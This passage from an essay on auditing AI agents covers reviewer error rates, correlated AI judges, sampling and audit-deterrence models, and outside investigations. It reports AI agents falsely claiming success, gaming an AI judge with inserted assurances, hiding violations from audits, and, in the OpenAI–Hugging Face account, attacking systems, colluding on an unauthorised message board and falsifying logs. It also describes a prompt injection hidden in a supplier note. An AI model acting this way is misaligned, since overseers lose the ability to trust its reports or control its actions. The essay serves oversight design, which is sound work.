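The same calculation applies to FaithDetector. In its test, about one claim in five was unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were right. If only 20 claims in 1,000 were unfaithful and its error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag 22 faithful ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. If a reviewer's error rates stay the same, its flags become less reliable as the agent it checks becomes more accurate.

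The mix of cases can also distort comparisons between reviewers. Advani reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the word-counting program caught 72% of false successes and the best AI judge caught 13%. Judging by the published figures, about 7% of the runs in the program's test were false successes, compared with nearly half in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could catch only about a fifth of the false successes in its test by flagging 10% of the runs. The AUROC scores, 0.83 for the program and 0.64 for the judge, are a fairer comparison because they do not depend on the mix. The program still does better on this measure, but by much less.

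### Whether a second model is independent

An owner might have a second AI model check the first one's verdicts. This helps only to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes.

A model may show self-preference, which means judging its own output more favourably than equally good output from another model. If the coffee shop's reviewer runs on the same model as its manager, it may accept the manager's reasoning and phrasing too readily. The owner can test for this by giving the reviewer pairs of reports with the same planted errors, one in the manager's words and one in another model's. If the reviewer catches fewer errors in the manager's version, the owner should replace the reviewer.

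Mythos 5's criticism of Anthropic's draft about Opus 5 suggests that a review can have some value even when the reviewer is from the same family of models. But Mythos 5 could compare that draft with the company's internal discussions.

Choosing a reviewer from another company should reduce self-preference, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the three wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and also more correlated between accurate models. Some of the agreement may occur because one wrong answer is closer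 to the truth than the others, so any good model would be more likely to choose it.

Newer results on AI judges are similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) measured the errors of ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

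Even a correlation of 0.21 can greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose two reviewers, each with Claude Sonnet 5's error rates, check the same 1,000 records as before, and the owner investigates only the records that both flag.

| Relationship between their errors | Altered records that both flag | Clean records that both flag | Share of joint flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
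| Independent | 4.8 | 2.5 | 66% |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 5.9 | 12.2 | 32% |
| Identical | 9.8 | 49 | 17% |

If the two reviewers' errors were independent, two flags on the same record would be good evidence that something was wrong. With a correlation of 0.21 among both altered and clean records, about two-thirds of the joint flags would be false alarms. Hossain and colleagues did not study altered logs, so the correlation for this task could be higher or lower.

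Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because judges share errors. By the usual formula for averages, n judges with an average correlation r provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, which is about 3.5 for ten judges with a correlation of 0.21. Hossain and colleagues found that up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems had a statistically significant winner only when they ignored the shared errors.

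Using a different kind of judge may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they reasoned at greater length. A decision model from a second company also shared errors with the language models on six of seven sets of graded material. The researchers could not determine the cause. The judges may have applied the instructions too literally or learnt similar habits in training. Alternatively, the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the judges' "errors" would be due to gaps in their instructions.

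Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of cases for which people have established the right answers. This shows how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. An owner can use the results to decide how to combine the judges' verdicts, and should decide this before the judges review new reports. For the coffee shop, the set could include old reports that the owner has checked against the bank statement, so that the answers don't come from another model.

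### Auditors that learn to make things look good

In the cases so far, reviewers make mistakes that somebody could in principle correct. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes an imagined future in which nobody can correct them. AI systems design factories, run firms and choose investments. People cannot follow what the systems are doing or why one design is better than another, so they train the systems to produce outcomes that people will later judge to be good.

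People know that an AI running a firm might cheat, so they use other AI systems as auditors. But they train the auditors on human judgements too. An auditor that finds a real problem scores well only if people recognise the problem, while one that makes everything look fine also scores well. The firms' reported results continue to look excellent even as they become less accurate. The AI systems do not need to coordinate for this to happen, because each is separately rewarded for making things look good.

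Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, assumed in the story that the technical problem would be somewhat harder, society would handle AI more competently, and the outcome would be worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, and did not offer it as his main forecast.

The mechanism has already appeared on a small scale in training. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learns to predict what an agent's tools will return. When an AI judge scored its predictions, the model began inserting assurances of success into them, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. In another project, an assistant called its own answers helpful or perfect until its developers gave it a rule against judging its own performance. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against a detector such as FaithDetector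 might similarly learn to evade it.

The coffee shop is very different from the factories in Christiano's story. If an AI auditor at the shop finds a missing refund, it can point to the bank's entry, and the owner will understand at once. The auditor can therefore score well by exposing problems. Christiano's story depends on problems that people could not recognise even if someone pointed them out. Such problems are more likely in an AI-run laboratory whose results only another AI can follow.

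The organisation in the story could buy its auditor from a different developer. This would remove some causes of agreement between the manager and the auditor, such as a flaw in one company's training data, and make deliberate cooperation between them less likely. But the research on shared errors suggests that the two models would still make many of the same mistakes. If both developers train their models to win people's approval, both models could learn to make things look good.

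Another reply is to compare the firm's claims with facts that neither the manager nor the auditor controls. *How Fast Can an Agent-Run Company Grow?* (Zinner, 2026) describes a fictional case in which agents connect small retailers' online stores to their accounting software. The agents copy a published example that wrongly records sales tax as revenue, and they write their tests from the same example, so every test passes. An accountant who works out separately where the tax should go would find the error, but a second AI that started from the same example might not.

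Outside checks may also affect what agents claim. In Advani's airline and shop simulations, where only the agent could change the company's records, just under half of the failed runs ended in a false claim of success. In the telephone simulation, where the customer could check whether the problem was solved, only 3% of failed runs did. Advani does not claim that the customer's ability to check caused the difference, because only one simulation allowed it and that simulation also differed from the others in other ways.

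People can also examine a few cases in depth. Instead of skimming 50 of the coffee shop's reports, the owner could spend a day on one, ringing the suppliers, weighing the beans and reading the emails behind each claim. The biologists discovered this way that the agent had used a single fly. The owner can also use the results to test the AI reviewer, which should have flagged any problem the owner found. A deep check helps less if no person can understand the evidence, as in Christiano's story, but few businesses have reached that point.

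The specialist writing in Financial Reporter recommends a similar division of work for financial advice. AI would check every file for missing documents and other gaps, while people outside the firm would still review the 10–20% of cases that firms have often sent them, concentrating on the riskiest. The specialist argues that people are still needed because a file can contain every required document and still record bad advice. The specialist also insures such firms, and so has an interest in their keeping the human checks.

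Companies can already buy audits in which AI does most of the work. Gaetano (2026), in *Cherry Hill Advisory touts AI agent-led EQAs*, reports that the American firm Cherry Hill Advisory now sells external quality assessments by a team of mainly AI agents. These are outside reviews of how well a company's internal auditors do their job. In July, the firm had announced a related service in which 19 agents plan audits, carry out fieldwork and organise the evidence, while experienced people lead every project and interpret the results (Cherry Hill Advisory, 2026). A customer whose own internal auditors use AI would need to know whether both teams' agents run on the same model, but the firm does not name its models or give error rates in the July announcement.

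## How many reports to check, and what checking changes

The coffee shop's owner cannot spend a day checking every Monday page, and a company that receives thousands of reports from agents can examine only a small share of them closely. Both have to decide how many reports to check and which ones. Checking may also change what an agent does, if the agent can take the checks into account.

### Checking at random

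Suppose a share p of an agent's reports are false, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks n of them at random. Each report is accurate with probability 1 − p, so all n are accurate with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false report is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of reports that are false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
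| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the share of wrong reports, p, is small, the number of checks needed is close to 3 divided by p. If an agent's reports were wrong about 37% of the time, as in the sample Yang and colleagues examined, seven checks would be enough.

A reviewer who checks 59 reports and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of all the reports are false. But if 2% were false, the reviewer would still find nothing wrong in 59 checks about 30% of the time.

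When there are many reports, the number of checks needed barely depends on how many there are. For example, 299 checks are enough for either 100,000 reports or ten million. Small collections need fewer checks, but a larger share of the reports has to be checked. The coffee shop produces 52 Monday pages a year, and if three are false, the owner has to check 33 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

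### Clusters and missed errors

The formula assumes the reviewer picks each item separately. Suppose a company has 1,000 weekly pages with four claims each, and 5% of the claims are false. If it picks 60 claims at random from the whole collection, it has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. To save time, it might instead check all four claims on each of 15 random pages. If the false claims all fall on the same 50 pages, this is equivalent to only 15 separate checks, and the chance drops to about 54%. Checking one claim on each of 60 random pages would keep it at about 95%.

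Errors can also cluster in time. If the coffee shop's agent moves to a new model in February, the owner can't learn much about its March reports from January's checks. The owner should spread the checks over the year and do extra ones after any major change.

Real reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer catches a share c of the false reports, p × c replaces p in the formula. When 5% of reports are false, a reviewer that catches 49% of them, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with altered records, would need 121 checks instead of 59.

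Even this correction is too optimistic if the reviewer always misses the same kind of error. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an agent that compares a company's orders, invoices and delivery receipts. In one example, a supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that causes the agent to leave out a mismatch. An auditor that runs on the same model and reads the same note may follow the instruction too. If it does, more checks by that auditor would not help, but a fixed program that compares only the figures would find the mismatch.

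A reviewer who misses some errors can still estimate how common they are. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI models on agents' logs that people had already labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate on clean logs, the strongest models caught nearly all the agents that cheated on a test and about 80% of those that hid their abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are very useful for measuring how common misbehaviour is, but not where someone needs to catch nearly every case.

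The correction is simple. Suppose an auditor that catches 80% of bad logs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones flags 125 logs out of 1,000. The estimated share of bad logs is:

(12.5% − 5%)/(80% − 5%) = 10%

About 100 of the logs are therefore bad. The auditor caught 80 of them, missed 20 and wrongly flagged 45 clean ones, but finding out which logs it got wrong takes further work. The estimate also depends on the two error rates, which someone has to measure on similar logs.

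### Checking by stakes

A random sample is as likely to include a £3 refund as an £8,000 payment. If the coffee shop's agent makes 2,000 payments in a year and one of them is ruinous, 59 random checks have a 3% chance of including it. The owner should therefore check every payment above a certain amount, as well as a random sample of the rest.

Auditors sometimes combine the two by sampling pounds instead of payments. Suppose the payments add up to £50,000. The auditor lists them in order, picks a random pound from the first £1,000, then checks the payments that contain that pound and every thousandth pound after it. This takes at most 50 checks. A payment of £1,000 or more is certain to be checked, while a £100 payment has a one in ten chance.

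An email from the agent could do more harm than any payment, for example if it wrongly tells a customer with a nut allergy that a cake contains no nuts. The owner can list the actions that could injure someone or that nobody can undo, and check all of them.

The owner still needs the random sample because they will not think of every danger, and because an agent could get around a fixed limit. For example, an agent that knows the owner checks all payments above £500 could split a £900 payment in two.

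A company can also use a cheap program to look for warning signs and pass only suspicious logs to a more expensive AI auditor. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a test of this method in two simulated systems, each with ten attacks and ten harmless runs. Both the two-step method and a full audit caught every attack without a false alarm, but the two-step method used 82% fewer tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) in one system and 86% fewer in the other. But ten attacks per system are too few to establish that the method is safe. A method that missed a quarter of all attacks would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

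### When an agent responds to audits

The analysis so far assumes that the share of false reports is fixed. But people who expect an audit may decide not to cheat, and an AI agent might do the same. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this choice for people who apply for benefits or credit. In its model, the expected gain from a false claim is the payment minus the penalty multiplied by the probability of an audit.

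They assume that an audit always exposes a false claim. If evidence can disappear, cheating doesn't pay when:

a × s × F ≥ G

Here a is the probability of an audit, s is the probability that the evidence survives, F is the penalty (including the loss of anything gained), and G is the gain from cheating.

Suppose the coffee shop's agent is trained to maximise a score. It would gain 10 points by falsely reporting that it had compared three suppliers, and would lose 100 if caught. If the evidence always survives, auditing one report in ten is enough to remove the expected gain from lying. If the evidence survives half the time, the owner has to audit one in five. If it survives only 5% of the time, the agent would lose only 5 points on average even if the owner audited every report, so it would still gain by lying. The owner would have to protect the evidence or raise the penalty.

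The model by Das and colleagues gives another reason to check high-stakes claims more often. Suppose a false claim about suppliers earns the agent 10 points and one about wasted stock earns it 40, with a penalty of 100 if either is caught. If the owner audits 25% of each kind, lying about suppliers loses the agent 15 points on average, but lying about stock gains it 15. Auditing 10% of the supplier claims and 40% of the stock claims would remove the average gain from both. If the two kinds are equally common, the total number of audits stays the same.

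### Gans and Holden on concealment

An agent may also respond to audits by hiding its violations better. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that chooses whether to do something unauthorised and how much effort to put into hiding it. For example, it might rewrite its command history or work through a part of the system with weaker logging. The company that provides the agent sets the penalties and decides how to randomise its audits.

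Their main finding is that more auditing deters some violations but makes the remaining ones better hidden. Suppose, for example, that three agents would gain 3, 7 and 20 points from a violation, and the penalty is 50. If an agent commits the violation openly, any audit will catch it. If the agent gives up 5 points to conceal it, only one audit in five will.

| | 10% of work audited | 30% of work audited |
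|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting openly | 5 points | 15 points |
| Expected cost of hiding the violation | 5 + 1 = 6 points | 5 + 3 = 8 points |
| Agents that still commit violations | Those that gain 7 and 20 | The one that gains 20 |
| How they do it | Openly | With concealment |
| Chance of catching each violator | 10% | 6% |

Tripling the audits has stopped one agent but made the other harder to catch. A manager who saw only the number of cases caught would think the problem had shrunk more than it had. Gans and Holden add that more auditing may lead an agent that keeps breaking the rules to do more harm to outsiders, since concealment can itself be harmful.

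The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that inspections can be rare if the penalty is severe enough. Penalties for employees are limited, because people can't pay more than they own and may refuse a job with such risks. The provider of an AI agent doesn't face these limits, because it writes the agent's training objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes.

In the example, the agent gains 20 points and has 15 left after concealment. With a penalty of 50, it would lose only 10 points on average even if all its work were audited. With a penalty of 5,000, auditing 1.5% of its work would be enough to deter it. But if it could erase all the evidence for 5 points, no audit rate would deter it, because it would never face the penalty.

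Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn beforehand which work will be audited, and the penalty can be larger than losing the reward for the task.

Keeping the agent from knowing about audits in advance matters most when audits are rare. Suppose the same agent could give up 1 point to find out whether an audit was coming, and then break the rules only when it was not. If the company audited 1.5% of its work, the agent could safely break the rules the other 98.5% of the time, however large the penalty. The company would have to audit 95% of the work to remove any gain from doing this. The coffee shop's owner can avoid the problem by rolling dice to decide whether to audit a report after the agent has filed it, and should not put the accountant's visits in a calendar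 that the agent can read.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* makes a related theoretical argument that an AI that cannot tell a real task from a test may either behave as its owner wants or reveal that it would not. This only works if the test is convincing, and agents sometimes suspect they are being tested, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues.

### Credit for stopping

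A company can also make violations less attractive by rewarding an agent for stopping. Suppose a task has no permitted solution, and the agent receives 100 points for apparent success but nothing for admitting that it is stuck. An auditor catches 90% of unauthorised attempts, but the only penalty is losing the 100 points. Cheating then earns 10 points on average, which is still more than the agent gets for honesty. If the company gives 15 points for a justified decision to stop, honesty becomes the better choice.

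The reward for stopping has to be modest, because an agent that received 60 points for it would score higher by abandoning any task on which it had less than a 60% chance of success. The company would also have to check some of the tasks that the agent called impossible.

Gans and Holden use their conditions to explain the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents were supposed to find answers by exploiting particular security flaws. Many already had the answers by unauthorised means, but they expected OpenAI to check how they had got them, so they kept attacking other systems to find a way round the check. OpenAI's grader never checked this.

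Most of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the agents expected disqualification at worst, so an unauthorised attempt could not leave them worse off than stopping. Agents that thought they had already been disqualified had nothing more to lose. Evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden therefore blame the size of the penalty and a grading method fixed in advance, both of which OpenAI chose.

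A small penalty for breaking the rules encourages an agent that has already broken them to confess but may not deter the violation, while a large one deters violations but discourages confession. A separate, larger penalty for continuing after a violation can resolve this conflict, provided that the agent cannot easily continue without leaving evidence.

### Whether agents respond to penalties

These results all assume that the agent maximises an objective that includes the penalty. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty might not change which action an agent prefers. They add that concealment may require no sacrifice from the agent if it uses the company's computing resources, which would make deterrence harder than in the example above. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* notes that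 the paper does not test the proposed controls in a working company.

The assumption is more plausible for a developer that can detect violations and penalise them in training. Højmark and colleagues found, using unfinished versions of o3, that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it believes the grader rewards.

The coffee shop's owner can't retrain the model and can only describe a penalty in its instructions. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested whether describing incentives in the prompt affects performance, using two models and 60 tasks in 240 runs, and found no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A policy that changed the resources given to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The agent may not have been responding to an incentive, since extra computing can help with a hard task anyway. Su measured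 success, not honesty, and did not test audits or penalties, so the result is only indirect evidence against threats in a prompt.

Models also respond differently to oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had AI agents set prices in a simulated two-seller market, where such agents tend to drift above competitive prices. They tried recording the agents' decisions, asking for one revision, and blocking decisions. Blocking brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price, while a request for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3 past it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high under all three. An owner who changes models therefore cannot assume the old checks will have the same effect.

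Penalties also cannot deter an agent from making a mistake it does not recognise, such as passing on a helper's false report in good faith. An audit can still find the error, and the owner can then fix the cause.

For these reasons, the owner should value audits mainly for the errors they find, and treat deterrence as a possible extra benefit. To test for deterrence, the owner could randomly choose half of the agent's tasks, warn it during those tasks that its reports may be audited, and then check the reports from all the tasks equally closely. A lower rate of false claims in the warned half would suggest that the warning works, though the agent might instead have hidden its violations better. The checks would need to use records that the agent cannot change.

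### When people cannot keep up

More monitoring may produce more warnings than people can investigate. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a regulator and a firm that engages in harmful conduct. When the regulator catches the firm, the firm can redesign the conduct, and the regulator then has to detect it again. If the regulator invests enough in AI monitoring, the firm gives up after the first detection. If the regulator invests less, it may repeatedly catch new versions without reducing the total harm. If the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the regulator has to invest more.

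The model is about firms, but a company could get into the same position with an agent. If the company blocked one unauthorised method at a time and the agent kept finding others, each detection would create work without solving the problem.

Jin and colleagues find that false alarms matter as much as the detection rate when a limited number of people have to review the flags. Suppose a company's reviewers can investigate 30 flags a day and its monitor produces 40, of which 30 are false alarms. After 20 working days, 200 flags are waiting, and a new one waits more than six working days. If a real problem costs £500 a day until someone stops it, that delay adds more than £3,000. Halving the false alarms would reduce the flags to 25 a day, which the reviewers could handle. A monitor that caught more problems but also raised more false alarms would make the wait longer.

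The company could also raise the level of suspicion needed for human review when the queue is long. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a threshold that depends on both the backlog and the AI's current reliability. The company would still need a separate route for serious cases, so that a possible safety problem did not wait behind doubtful refunds.

### The cost of checking

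AI may reduce the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the main limit on economic growth will become people's capacity to verify work and take responsibility for it. They call the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the "measurability gap". If companies use the unverified work anyway, they expect a drift towards a "hollow economy" whose output appears useful but is not. Their theory is about the future and does not measure how much worthless work agents produce now.

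Checking 299 randomly chosen reports at 15 minutes each takes about 75 hours, whether an agent writes 100,000 reports a year or ten million. A company can therefore find out whether the error rate is below 1% without spending more time on checks as the agent's output grows. But at a 1% error rate, that growth would raise the number of false reports from 1,000 a year to 100,000. If each could hurt a customer, knowing the rate is not enough, and the company has to either check far more reports or limit what the agent can do.

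Checking with AI reduces the human work but can still be expensive. Hall and Thompson report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI use while investigating the Hugging Face attack. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long, and a very large message board. METR also warned that its analysis agents might have made mistakes that its staff missed, so people would have had to do more checking to be sure of the findings.

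## Outside auditors and investigators

An owner who pays for checks also has to decide who chooses the reviewer, who handles the payment and who supplies the records. If the coffee shop's owner leaves all this to the agent, the agent might hire the accountant who asks the fewest questions, pay the bill from the shop's account and send files it has picked itself.

### Reviewers inside the organisation

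Large companies usually divide control between three groups, an arrangement internal auditors call the three lines model. Managers run the operation and its everyday checks. A separate risk or compliance function sets limits and monitors whether managers keep to them. Internal auditors examine the work of both.

Internal auditors are employees, so their independence depends largely on whom they answer to. A head of internal audit who reported to the head of purchasing could lose a promotion or part of next year's budget for criticising purchasing. Companies therefore commonly have the head of internal audit report to the board, usually through an audit committee that approves the audit plan and helps decide who holds the job. The chief executive may still handle practical matters such as expenses.

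The same lines can work when an AI agent runs the purchasing department. The agent places the orders, a risk team sets its spending limit, and an internal auditor compares the orders with the bank's list and tells the board what does not match. But the auditor has to report directly to the board. If another agent condenses the auditor's 30 pages into five lines for the directors, management's software filters what they learn about management.

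Even a well-placed internal auditor depends on the company for a salary. The board may prefer not to publicise a problem, such as when it is about to sell the business. Lenders and customers can't appoint the internal auditor, question them or read their reports. An outside audit adds a reviewer whose career does not depend on one company, but the company often chooses and pays that reviewer too.

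### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when a company no longer chooses its auditor or controls the fee. Many factories there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Normally, the factory hired and paid the auditor, and could hire a different one the next year if it disliked the results.

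The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new rules and kept the other 240 under the old system. Under the new rules, each factory got a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers also repeated the measurements at some factories soon after the audit, which is called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

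Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%, so at least 52% of factories broke the limit but had a report that cleared them. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. A similar pattern would be weekly sales figures that repeatedly fall just above the level at which the owner has threatened to replace the agent.

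Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. In response, the factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between factories. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully only under the new ones. This suggests that the old rules had led to the false reports, and that the state did not need to find more honest auditors.

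The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the main comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed. The setting also suited back-checks, because an engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney a few weeks later. A back-check on an AI manager has to rely on records, because nobody can rerun the week in which the coffee shop's agent claims to have compared three suppliers.

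A lender to the coffee shop could still copy most of the design. It could keep a list of accountants, pick one at random each year, pay them from a fee included in the loan, and send a second accountant to repeat a few of the checks. The lender should apply the same rules even if the reviewer is an AI model. Although the model has no fee to lose, the company that sells it does, and if the shop can switch to a product that raises fewer objections, that company has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

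### When an AI company rates its own AI

AI companies now face these questions about appointment, pay and information on a large scale, because their agents do a growing share of their research and generate much of the evidence about it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

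The figure may be accurate, but outsiders can't tell. If the models give Claude too much credit, having more models rate the same work would not reveal it. An outside auditor could pick rated projects at random and have researchers who had not seen the models' ratings rate them from the underlying records. The auditor could then publish how often the researchers and the models disagreed. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would prefer the figure to be too high or too low, since a high figure advertises Claude but also alarms people who worry about AI building its own successors.

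Anthropic has let outsiders test some of its other claims. In February 2026 it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It gave METR extra, unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. According to METR's list of publications, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

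So an invited reviewer can publish unwelcome findings. This may be partly because METR does not depend on fees from the companies it reviews. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But Anthropic decided what to share and could have chosen not to ask for a review.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI discovered that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Two were on METR's staff, and the third came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

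They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Agents had also falsified some of their logs.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI then invited them back twice, partly because their draft reports had listed gaps in the data, and they worked there for six days in total. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

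OpenAI set the period for the outside review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May, or the break-ins some agents went on to carry out on more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

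The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. One question, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

Within these limits, they ran what a financial auditor would recognise as a completeness test. They drew a random sample of 100 messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of the activity itself because many had small gaps. The test is limited because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

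OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some background on how the main model was trained and used. The investigators could not veto these cuts. Instead, they stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't see the removed material, but they have the investigators' assessment of whether it mattered.

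METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. This accounts for the roughly $400,000 of AI use that Hall and Thompson mention.

The three investigators could not read about 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious. Another analysis agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand but could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

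### The dispute over its independence

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, objected that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability and asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

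Others doubted the result itself. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) stresses the short time the investigators spent on site and their reliance on AI. It quotes a post in which Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, described the analysis agents' output as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The magazine has an interest in the dispute because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the investigators' report supports both points.

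Wijk and colleagues reply to much of this in the report. They describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and note that OpenAI gave them broader data when they asked. They argue that nobody could have done a similar investigation without AI in the time available. They stand by their answers to the seven questions.

METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They admit that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating cuts, though not their substantive conclusions. Nobody had offered them a fee, but like the auditors in Gujarat, they had to consider whether anyone would invite them next time.

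The critics are more persuasive about the limits on the investigation than about its findings. The report contains findings that embarrassed OpenAI, and nothing in it suggests that the company dictated a conclusion. But the investigators could ask only the questions OpenAI agreed to, and the questions they couldn't ask include the ones that matter most for preventing another attack.

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a list of what such an investigation needs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, which readers can compare with what the investigators had in August.

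| What METR wants investigators to have | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had shut off, including to its own researchers |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
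| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| For the deepest investigations, tests that remove parts of the training data and observe the effect | Out of scope |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. By that standard, the August report was a reasonable first stage. It would be a poor substitute for a full investigation, especially if OpenAI or anyone else treated it as the final account of the incident.

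### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much checking it involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels for audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Its lead author works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and its dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon.

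| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system from the outside, some internal information, and the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| Moderate | Several months or more | Parts of the inside of key systems, samples of training logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Problems in anything they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
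| High | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | Continuous | Everything, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

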